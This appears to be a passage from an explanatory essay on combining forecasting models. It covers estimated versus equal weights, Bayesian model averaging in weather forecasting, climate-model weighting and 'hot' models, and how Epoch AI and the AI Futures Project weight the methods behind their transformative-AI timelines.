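A forecaster who doesn't know the best weight has to estimate it. With 40 past forecasts and bell-shaped errors, the estimate is typically about 0.15 away from the best weight of 0.6, while equal weights are only 0.1 away. The average squared error is then about 86, worse than with equal weights. Estimated weights would begin to have a lower average squared error than equal weights after about 85 forecasts, or 21 years of quarterly results.

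This assumes that the models' skill stays the same. If A and B swap error rates after the forecaster has learned the weights, the best weight on A becomes 0.4. Even a perfect estimate of the old weight then gives an error of 88, while equal weights still give 85. Compared with equal weights, learned weights gain 1 point if the models' skill lasts and lose 3 if it reverses, so in this example they are worth using only if skill is at least three times as likely to last as to reverse.

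Equal weights do badly when one model is much worse than the other. If B's typical miss were 20 points and the covariance were still 60, equal weights would give an error of 155, compared with 100 for A alone. Estimated weights would then beat equal weights after about four forecasts. The puzzle therefore applies mainly to models with similar accuracy, and nobody knows whether the existing AI timeline models are similarly accurate.

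Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis (2009) gave the estimation-error explanation for the case in which equal weights are exactly optimal, where estimating the weights can only add error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) adds that the usual statistical tests can rarely detect whether one set of weights is better than another. In one simulation, the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, but the test found them significantly better than equal weights less than half the time with samples of up to 1,000 observations, half of them used for evaluation. A study that finds no significant difference between weighting schemes may therefore have too little data to detect one.

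Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting each model first and estimating the weights afterwards. They show in theory that fitting the models and weights together avoids the problem in large samples, and the method also worked on a series of daily share returns. But in the simulation by Yao and colleagues with 3 to 50 observations, joint fitting did worse than stacking. A hub could not use joint fitting anyway, because each team builds and fits its own model.

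Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that part of the puzzle comes from using a method for the wrong purpose. Some methods aim only to match the best single forecast, while others try to beat it by combining forecasts. If a combination would be much better than any single forecast, a method that aims only to match the best one can easily lose to a simple average. They suggest including the simple average as a candidate, so that the method can fall back on it when the data do not support anything more complicated.

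### The weather method called BMA

Weather forecasting has a well-known success for a method called Bayesian model averaging. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, applied it to temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. They combined five runs of one weather model, each starting from a different estimate of current conditions. The method corrects each run's forecast for bias and puts a bell curve around it to represent the remaining error. It then chooses the weights and the width of the curves to maximise

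$$\sum_{s,t} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, g_k(y_{st} \mid f_{kst}),$$

where $f_{kst}$ is run $k$'s corrected forecast for place $s$ and time $t$, $y_{st}$ is the temperature observed there, and $g_k$ is the bell curve. The data come from the previous 25 days.

This is the stacking formula in different notation, with the sum over models inside the logarithm. Raftery and colleagues call $w_k$ the posterior probability that run $k$ is the best, but they allow a different run to be best at each place and time, so the weight estimates how often run $k$ is best. The method differs from stacking as Yao and colleagues define it mainly because it fits the bias corrections and the curves' width to the same 25 days as the weights, instead of leaving observations out.

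In one example, five forecast runs received weights of 0.38, 0.27, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.03. Textbook posterior weights would have been far more extreme. The two most accurate runs had typical errors of 3.11 and 3.17 degrees. If each run's errors were independent and followed a bell curve with its own width, the odds in favor of the more accurate run would be about 200 million to 1 after 1,000 observations. The run with a weight of 0.03 was the third most accurate, but it added almost nothing because its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the second.

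The combined forecasts were well calibrated. Their 90% intervals contained the observed temperature 90.0% of the time. The range of the five original forecasts contained it only 29% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from a calibrated ensemble of five. The typical error of the combined forecast was 2.94 degrees, compared with 3.18 for the simple average of the uncorrected runs and 3.01 for the best corrected run. The comparison did not include an equal-weight average of the corrected runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weights.

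The ensemble BMA that political scientists use is adapted from this method, and the same caution applies to both. The weather results are evidence for correcting biases, widening intervals that are too narrow and fitting mixture weights to past forecasts, but they are not evidence for posterior weights.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Once the weights are set, the forecaster still has to choose whether to combine the models' probabilities or their quantiles. The FluSight Network and the weather method average the probabilities that the models give to each outcome, while the COVID-19 hub combined their quantiles. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains when each approach makes sense.

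The difference is greatest when the forecasts do not overlap. Suppose a hospital can handle 450 admissions next month. One model predicts 100 to 200 admissions and another predicts 400 to 600, with every number in each range equally likely.

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 50% chance of 100–200 and 50% chance of 400–600 | Evenly spread over 250–400 |
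| Mean | 325 | 325 |
| Standard deviation | 181 | 43 |
| Chance of more than 450 admissions | 37.5% | 0% |

Averaging the quantiles puts all the probability in a range that both models rule out. It also hides the risk of running out of beds, although one of the models considers that likely. Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement, because the variance of the result is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means:

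$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2.$$

As in the earlier example of timelines centred on 2040 and 2060, this extra width is useful if the models describe different futures and misleading if they differ only because of noise. Howerton and colleagues illustrate both cases with a simulated epidemic. When four models made different assumptions about whether immunity wears off, averaging probabilities gave the better forecast of total cases for 84% of simulated outcomes. For the height of the peak, which depended little on immunity, averaging quantiles was better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the rates used in the models.

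In the weather data, two of the corrected forecasts for one town in June 2000 were near 12°C and the other three were between 17.6°C and 19.2°C. The combined distribution had two peaks, and the actual temperature was 19.4°C. Averaging the quantiles with the same weights would have produced a single peak at about 15°C, where none of the forecasts lay.

Howerton and colleagues note that a set of models may need both quantile averaging and probability averaging. For AI timelines, one could average quantiles across forecasters who use the same model with slightly different inputs, then average probabilities across models that assume different causes of progress.

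### Medians

The COVID-19 hub began by averaging the teams' quantiles, but in July 2020 it switched to taking the median at each quantile level. Teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large backlog of old deaths in a single week, and some models treated it as a real surge. If four teams forecast 100, 110, 120 and 130 deaths and a fifth forecasts 5,000 by mistake, the mean is 1,092 but the median is 120. Ray and colleagues' most consistent result was that the equal-weight median usually had a lower average error and a less severe worst case than the equal-weight mean.

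A median needs no past scores, so it is attractive when outcomes are scarce. But it discounts a lone outlying forecast whether that forecast is right or wrong. When a single model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, its forecast barely affected the equal-weight median of all the models. A median is also vulnerable to copies, because any group of similar models that makes up more than half of the set determines the result. If four AI models give a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and a fifth gives 60% because it alone includes AI systems speeding up AI research, the mean is 16% and the median is 5%. The median is safer if the fifth model contains an error, but it discards the most important information in the set if the other four have left out a real effect.

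## Weighted ensembles in climate projection

Climate scientists project warming for the end of the century, so they can only compare their models with past and present climate, whereas weather and epidemic forecasters can wait for the outcome and score theirs on it. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, and climate scientists have argued for two decades about how to weight models despite it.

Most climate projections come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. Its fifth and sixth generations of models are called CMIP5 and CMIP6. Each experiment assumes a scenario for future emissions, so the models do not have to predict what governments and companies will do.

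### One model, one vote

The standard practice was to average all the models equally and treat their spread as the uncertainty. Climate scientists call this "model democracy". Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, gives a simple argument for it. If $n$ models project $m_1, \dots, m_n$, their mean is $M$ and the outcome is $x$, then

$$(M - x)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - x)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - M)^2.$$

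The squared error of the mean projection equals the average squared error of the models minus the variance of their projections. Suppose three models project 3, 4 and 5°C of warming and the outcome is 3.5°C. Their squared errors average 0.92, but the mean projection of 4°C has a squared error of only 0.25. Two of the models do as well as the mean in this example, but nobody could have known in advance which two.

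The same equation shows that averaging helps little when models share an error. If the three models had projected 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1°C because they shared a faulty treatment of clouds, averaging would have reduced the squared error by less than 0.01. Their close agreement would also have looked like strong evidence for 5°C.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, identify four assumptions behind model democracy: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they are scattered around reality, and their range represents the real uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of these holds. Many centres borrow ideas or large parts of their code from one another, and some models reproduce today's climate much worse than others. All the models may also omit the same processes, which would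 bias the whole set and make its range too narrow. Nobody designed the set to sample the possibilities. Weigel points out that its make-up depends mostly on the number of modelling centres and on their budgets and priorities.

Averaging can also hide a change that every model predicts. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010) warns of this for rainfall. If one model predicts 20% more rain only in the north and another predicts the same increase only in the south, the average shows 10% more in both places, which neither model predicts.

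Equal weighting lasted partly because nobody could agree on a replacement. How well a model reproduces observed rainfall is easy to measure, but there is no accepted way to convert that into skill at projecting the future. Some scientists also consider it inappropriate to remove models from an international assessment. Knutti and colleagues suggest asking which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity, instead of which model is best. A model could then get a large weight for Arctic ice and a small one for tropical rain.

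### Accuracy and similarity

Knutti and colleagues give model $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}},$$

and then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The distance $D_i$ is the difference between the model's output and the observations, such as the typical difference in temperature across a map. The numerator is 1 for a perfect match and approaches zero as the distance grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma_D$.

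The denominator reduces the weight of models that are similar to others in the set. $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. An identical model adds 1 to the denominator and a very different one adds almost nothing, so the denominator roughly counts how many versions of model $i$ are in the set. The width $\sigma_S$ sets how close two models must be to count as versions of each other.

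Suppose models A and B are near-copies and model C comes from a separate centre. A and B are each 0.4 from the observations and C is 0.5 from them. A and B are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.8 from C. Both widths are 0.5. Then

- A and B: $e^{-0.64} / (1 + 0.96 + 0.08) = 0.53/2.04 = 0.26$ each
- C: $e^{-1} / (1 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.37/1.15 = 0.32$

If A projects 5.0°C of warming, B 4.8°C and C 3.0°C, the choice of weights has these effects:

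| Weighting | A | B | C | Mean warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.3°C |
| Accuracy only | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 4.4°C |
| Accuracy and similarity | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 4.2°C |

C is the least accurate model but gets the largest weight, because A and B are counted almost as one model and split that weight between them. Deleting B would leave the mean at 4.2°C.

The result depends heavily on $\sigma_D$. Reducing it to 0.2 cuts C's weight from 0.38 to 0.09, and raising it to 2 increases C's weight to 0.46. If the other width, $\sigma_S$, is tiny, every model counts as independent, and if it is huge, every model counts as a copy of every other. In both cases the penalty is the same for every model, so it makes no difference to the weights.

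The numerator has the form of a likelihood with bell-curve errors, so the accuracy part of the scheme resembles a posterior weight. But $D_i$ is an average over the map, so adding grid points does not make the weights more extreme. The scheme in effect tempers the likelihood, raising it to a power that shrinks as the data grow, which keeps the weights from collapsing onto one model.

Knutti and colleagues tested the scheme on Arctic sea ice, where equal weights are especially hard to defend. Some models simulated almost no September ice today, and others simulated more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. The full set gave no clear result for the end of the century. In a moderate-emissions scenario, the weighted set pointed to a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

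### Weighted projections of global warming

*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied an updated version of the scheme to 33 CMIP6 models. It measured accuracy over 1980–2014 using the geographical patterns and year-to-year variability of temperature and air pressure, along with the temperature trend.

The trend was the measure most closely related to future warming, but also the noisiest. Runs of a single model from slightly different starting conditions produced trends that differed about as much as trends from different models. A model could therefore match the observed trend by chance, so Brunner and colleagues gave the trend half the weight and divided the rest among the other four measures.

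The table shows projected warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100. The likely range should contain the outcome with a probability of 66%.

| Emissions scenario | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted | Likely range, weighted | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1°C | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | −24% |
| Very high | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | −13% |

The projections fell because several models that project high future warming matched the observations poorly. The highest-ranked model received a weight of about 0.13, roughly four times an equal share, and the three lowest each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. These differences are modest compared with the posterior weights of 1.00 in the macroeconomic study.

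Brunner and colleagues tested the similarity penalty by entering one run of an existing model as if it were a new model. When they did this with MIROC6, which is unlike any other model in the set, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. When they did it with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, because several existing models already shared its components, and most of those models lost weight too. Measuring similarity from output alone can therefore detect shared code.

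The scheme can also treat accurate, independent models as copies and penalise them, because two models that are both close to reality will be close to each other. Knutti and colleagues think this mattered little in their data, where models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other.

### Perfect-model tests

Knutti and colleagues explain why the weights can rarely be tested by setting them with data up to 1990 and scoring the projections for 2020. The early records are short and often poor, 30 years may be too short for a trend to stand out from natural variability, and modellers have already used the later data to develop their models. The projections can also be scored against only one real climate.

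Climate scientists use a *perfect-model test*. They remove one model from the set and treat its simulated past as the observed past. They weight the remaining models by how well they match that past, then compare the weighted projection with the removed model's simulated future. They repeat this for each model in the set.

The test can also set $\sigma_D$. Knutti and colleagues chose 0.37, the smallest value at which the weighted 90% range contained the stand-in's future about 90% of the time. Close relatives of the stand-in had made its future too easy to predict, so using only one model per institution raised the value to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider.

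Brunner and colleagues ran a stricter version, taking the stand-ins from 27 models of the previous generation, CMIP5, and excluding the CMIP6 models directly descended from each stand-in. They scored the whole projected distribution. Across the two scenarios and two future periods, weighting improved the median score by about 12% to 22% over equal weights. It made the projection worse in about 15% of cases, by as much as 25%. In the worst case, weighting by the stand-in's simulated past favoured models with less warming, but the stand-in then warmed more than the equal-weight average.

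Perfect-model tests assume that reality differs from the models in the same way as the models differ from one another. If every model omits the same feedback, so does the model standing in for reality, and the weights can pass the test and still fail in the real world. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence against a weighting scheme than passing it is evidence in favor. Knutti and colleagues call it "a necessary test to pass".

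### When weighting does more harm than good

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) drew on seasonal forecasting, where outcomes arrive every year. They used 40 years of retrospective summer temperature forecasts from two systems. Weighting the two equally was clearly better than using either alone, and weights estimated from all 40 years were better still. But weights estimated from fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights. If each outcome is a 20-year average, as in many climate projections, collecting 20 separate outcomes would take 400 years.

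In a simplified mathematical model of climate projection, wrong weights can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights improve it, particularly when natural variability is large.

A small example shows how variability causes this. Suppose two models have independent errors, with mean squared errors of 1 and 4. The best weight on the first is 0.8. If each projection comes from a single run, and random variability adds 5 to both mean squared errors, they become 6 and 9. The best weight then falls to 0.6, which gives a combined mean squared error of 3.60, compared with 3.75 for equal weights. Keeping the weight at 0.8, which reflects the quality of the models but ignores the variability, gives 4.20.

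Past accuracy may also be the wrong basis for weighting climate models. Weigel notes that approximations that work in today's climate may fail in a warmer one, and that feedbacks that are small now may become large. Many studies have found only a weak relationship between how well a model simulates the present and what it projects. Weigel concludes that equal weights are often safer unless what scientists can observe is clearly linked to what they want to predict.

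Knutti, a co-author of the 2010 paper, was readier to use weights by 2017. Knutti and colleagues argue that weighting models by irrelevant measures of accuracy amounts to weighting them at random, which should do little harm when there are many models. If all the models are equally accurate and have independent errors, replacing equal weights with random ones raises the average's expected squared error from 3% to 6% of a single model's with 33 models, but from 20% to 33% with five. The short list of AI timeline models is closer to the five-model case.

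### The models that ran too hot

Whether to weight climate models equally became an urgent question with CMIP6, because some of its models had an unusually high *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 27% of CMIP6 models had a higher sensitivity than any CMIP5 model, and 18% were above 5°C. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

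Meanwhile, other evidence supported a narrower range. A 2020 review combined historical observations, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, used such evidence in its 2021 report to put the likely range at 2.5–4°C.

The IPCC then stopped using the plain model average for its main temperature projections. Its chapter *Future Global Climate* explicitly combined model projections with other evidence, for the first time in an IPCC report. It averaged two temperature ranges. The first was the average of the ranges from three studies that had used observed warming to constrain the CMIP6 projections. The second came from an *emulator*, a simple climate model that runs quickly, with its climate sensitivity set to match the new assessment.

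The emulator effectively received a weight of one half, and each of the three studies a weight of one sixth. This again uses equal weights, but for two kinds of evidence instead of for individual models, so duplicating a hot model would no longer count as extra evidence. The two kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because the record of historical warming influenced both.

The assessed warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. The method produced only global figures, so researchers studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the individual models, and many kept averaging all of them. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged them to stop, and the Carbon Brief article by the same researchers describes two simpler options.

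One option is to drop any model whose *transient climate response*, the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, lies outside 1.4–2.2°C. This removes about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections. The other is to keep every model but compare them at the same amount of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each one reaches it. This separates the effects of that warming from its timing.

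Some scientists objected to setting the hot models aside. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied in *Nature* with *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models*, and *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) defends high-sensitivity simulations for exploring "what if" questions. The Carbon Brief authors partly agree. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, and recommend using the hot models to study such unlikely but severe outcomes. An engineer designing a sea wall might therefore take seriously a model that hardly affects the best estimate.

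### Weighting the ensemble as a whole

By June 2026, climate scientists widely accepted weighting models by both accuracy and independence, according to *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026). They still used several methods, which differed mainly in much the same way as posterior weights and stacking. The Knutti scheme scores each model separately, while other methods choose the weights that make the weighted average match the observations. Climate scientists often call these methods BMA, after the weather-forecasting method, although the methods do not use textbook posterior weights.

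Adding copies of a model affects the weights much as it does with posterior weights if each model is scored separately, and much as it does with stacking if the weighted average is scored. In one example from Grusdt and colleagues, the first model was perfect in the eastern half of the world and the second in the western half, with equally large errors elsewhere, so each should have had half the weight. With ten copies of the second model, scoring each model separately cut the first model's weight to about 1/11, while scoring the average left it at one half. Grusdt and colleagues conclude that scoring the average needs no separate penalty for similarity between models.

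Weighted averaging tends to understate uncertainty, because an average of models always lies within their range. The result can also depend on the prior for the weights, as Grusdt and colleagues found with 38 CMIP6 models and the sensitivity estimate from the 2020 review. When they treated every possible set of weights as equally likely, the weighted sensitivity stayed close to the unweighted average. With a prior that favoured more uneven weights, it fell to about 3°C.

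With 38 models, the first prior is less neutral than it sounds, because almost every set of weights gives an average near the middle. The standard deviation of the weighted average is 16% of the standard deviation across the models under the first prior, compared with 71% under the second.

### From models to probabilities about the world

Better weights may not be enough to turn model results into probabilities. If 30 of 40 models project more than 3°C of warming, the real chance of that much warming is not necessarily 75%. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" for a hypothetical world where researchers judge simulations against other simulations. A perfect-model test fits this definition because it treats one model's output as the truth and judges the other models against it.

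Thompson and Smith begin with errors in a model's structure. A model with slightly wrong equations can eventually produce large errors, even from a perfect starting point. Forecasters can represent uncertainty about a parameter or a starting condition by trying many values, but there is no obvious way to put a probability distribution over all the equations someone might have written. Thompson and Smith see no reason why a handful of imperfect models should supply one.

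Thompson and Smith use the term "Big Surprise" for an important event that the models cannot produce. Their example is the banking collapse of 2007–08, which central banks' DSGE models may have ruled out because those models had no financial sector.

Forecasters who make the same kind of forecast repeatedly can learn how far to trust their models by checking the results. For a distant, one-off outcome, Thompson and Smith recommend using expert judgement instead, including an explicit probability of a "Big Surprise". They cite the IPCC's 2013 report, in which the IPCC gave only about a two-thirds chance that warming by 2100 would fall within the models' 90% range. That judgement raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger change than most weighting schemes would make.

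Climate models rest on physics. Knutti and colleagues say that confidence in projections has to come from understanding how the climate works and whether a model captures the relevant processes. Energy and water must balance in any climate, so scientists have good reason to distrust a model that doesn't balance them, even if it matches recent temperatures. Scientists can also test models against ancient climates, which were very different from today's.

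This is a strong reason to think that climate models contain information about the future, but it does not determine how to weight them. The hot models used the same basic physics as the others. Researchers have traced their high sensitivity to clouds and fine particles in the air, which global models have to approximate. The IPCC narrowed the range using expert judgement and evidence from outside the model ensemble, which is close to what Thompson and Smith recommend.

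### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI timeline models have no comparable physics. No conservation law links training computation to a system's abilities, or those abilities to economic growth, so a forecaster cannot reject a model for breaking one. There is also no equivalent of the ice-age test, because growth models already use the closest precedents for transformative AI, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, to make their forecasts.

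The Knutti scheme also needs models with comparable outputs. Every climate model produces temperatures and pressures for the same places and years, so researchers can measure its distance from the observations and from every other model. A growth model projects economic output, while the biological anchors model estimates when a training run becomes affordable. Forecasters can compare the dates the two models give, but agreement on a date would not show whether the models share assumptions.

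Climate scientists also leave the hardest social questions out of their models by assuming an emissions scenario. AI forecasters could similarly estimate what would happen under a given level of investment or regulation, but a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive still needs a probability for each scenario.

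## How published AI timelines combine their models

Forecasters of transformative AI also combine models, but the best-known forecasts mostly use weights chosen by judgement. In the 2020 biological anchors report, Cotra weighted several estimates of training computation this way, so the report is itself a mixture of models. The estimates include ones based on a human lifetime and on evolution, and others that start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome.

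The choice of weights matters because the highest estimate is 28 orders of magnitude above the lowest. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even if fivefold annual growth continued, crossing that range would take 40 years.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two later models, GATE and Davidson's model of AI takeoff, estimate the training requirement by the same method as Cotra. A forecaster who gave all three models equal weight would count that method three times.

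### Epoch's ratings

For Epoch AI's 2023 review of other people's models, eight of its staff judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be "essentially accurate". Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, then averaged them across the eight people.

| Model | Average weight | Range across staff | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
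| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Past shifts in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Count of research insights still needed | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Simulation of a whole human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' probabilities, as in BMA, but with weights set by judgment instead of posterior weights. Epoch AI justified this average as BMA does, by treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. But scaling the answers to add up to 1 removes any probability a respondent gave to all five models being wrong. A respondent who gave biological anchors a 10% chance of being accurate, and the other four models 10% in total, would end up giving biological anchors a weight of one half.

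The staff disagreed about the weights enough to change the result. The chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050 is about 41% with the weights of the staff member who most favoured biological anchors, and about 16% with the weights of the one who favoured them least.

Epoch AI combined the judgement-based forecasts separately and by a different rule, the geometric mean of odds. If two forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 50%, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 3, or 25%, compared with a plain average of 30%. Epoch chose this rule because each forecaster had presumably already considered all the evidence, whereas each model started from different assumptions.

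The combined median was 2089 for the five models and 2045 for the five judgement-based forecasts. Epoch AI warned that these dates depended on how the forecasts were weighted, and even more on the method used to combine them. Small technical choices also affected the results. The published average for the models gives an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, but averaging the five published probabilities with the same weights gives 6%, probably because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging.

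### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mixed three methods in a forecast it published in August 2026. The forecast's milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could arrive well before AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

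Each of the three methods estimates the level of *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) at which the Automated Coder arrives. A larger model shared by all three projects the growth of effective compute and converts each estimate into a date.

The first method extrapolates the trend in time horizon, the length of task an AI system can finish, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The forecaster guesses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extends the trend to that point. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one. At seven months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by 11 months. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

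The shape of the trend matters even more. If every doubling takes as long as the last, growth is exponential. If each takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes six months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$6 + 6(0.9) + 6(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{6}{1 - 0.9} = 60 \text{ months.}$$

The time horizon then becomes infinite in five years, whether it starts at one minute or one day. The group argues for some such curve on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. However, the assumption can fix the date almost regardless of the measurements. A detailed outside critique of the earlier *AI 2027* timeline model made this assumption a central target, and Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, agreed to make several changes in response.

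The second method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If $U$ is today's uplift, $U^*$ is the uplift at the milestone and $U - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, a simple version gives

$$\text{months remaining} = d \times \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These give 5 × log<sub>2</sub> 19 = 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time has these effects:

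| Change | Reason for considering it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Low end of a METR study that METR considers biased downwards | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | Average in an April 2026 staff survey at Anthropic, an AI developer | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | Trend in Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | Median from the full model | September 2028 |

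Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 moves the date by only about four months, which supports the group's view that this threshold is less of a problem than the required time horizon. Measuring today's uplift is harder. The survey trend is based on a median of 1.25 among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and a geometric mean of 4 from a later survey, which are not directly comparable. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time partly out of deference to other researchers.

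A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog raised the more basic objection that speeding up human programmers is not evidence that AI can work without them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the uplift would be 20-fold, but the company would still need its engineers. Someone replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how much remains. That is plausible if the last few per cent of the work isn't much harder to automate than the rest.

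The third method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The group modelled revenue as a function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and found that it had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and used a median rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue can also rise even without more capable AI, because customers adopt existing systems or because a company uses more of its computing power to serve them.

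### The authors' weights and dates

The authors ran the model separately with each method and mixed the results, using weights each author chose. They gave coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because they expect uplift to follow a simpler curve than the time horizon. They considered the time horizon easier to measure than uplift, and more directly related to coding ability than revenue is. In Kokotajlo's forecast, uplift had a weight of 49.9%, according to figures a reader copied from the forecast page.

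These reasons are sensible, but none is a measure of forecast accuracy. The AI Futures Project also changed its opinion of the methods quickly. In December 2025, it called METR's time-horizon tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and in April 2026 it still considered the time horizon the best single piece of evidence. By August, it preferred uplift. The change may well have been an improvement, but the group based it on an argument about which trend is easier to interpret, not on a test of which method had forecast better.

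The table shows the final forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), after each author's adjustments. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays from government intervention.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
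| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts lasted less than three months, until Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, replaced them in November with earlier dates.

The three authors used the same model and the same three methods, yet their medians spanned 26 months. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, three months after Lifland's median. The differences come from their parameter values, the weights they chose and their adjustments to the results. A planner who settled the weights on the three methods would still have to decide whose parameter values to use.

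### Adjustments for unknown errors

Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. These figures seemed too confident to Halstead, who cut them to 60% and 80%. The cut has roughly the same effect as giving 11–14% of the weight to another model in which the milestone comes after 2035. Halstead's reasons included unknown errors and the possibility that unreliable reasoning or poor alignment with human intentions would hold the systems back.

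Lifland also adjusted for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. In December 2025, these adjustments moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Lifland had some evidence for adjusting in this way. The *AI 2027* model had given a median of December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone, and Lifland had chosen 2030 instead. By the end of 2025, Lifland thought the later date was better, mainly because the group had changed the model. The milestone had not yet occurred, so neither date could be tested against the outcome.

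Kokotajlo moved in the opposite direction, narrowing the distribution slightly and making the median one month earlier. One reason was that he judged events to be moving at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and placed full coding automation 1.75 years later, so at 75% speed the wait would be 1.75/0.75 = 2.3 years, ending in mid-2027. At 60% speed, it would end in early 2028.

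Halstead's 10-point cut and Lifland's delay of more than a year were adjustments made outside the mixture. They changed the forecasts at least as much as a moderate change in the weights could have. If the three methods give similar dates, no set of weights can move the median far.

### What agreement between the methods shows

Kokotajlo's other reason for greater confidence was that the three methods gave nearly the same date "independently". The authors had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates they implied, except that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters. They acknowledged that they might still have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

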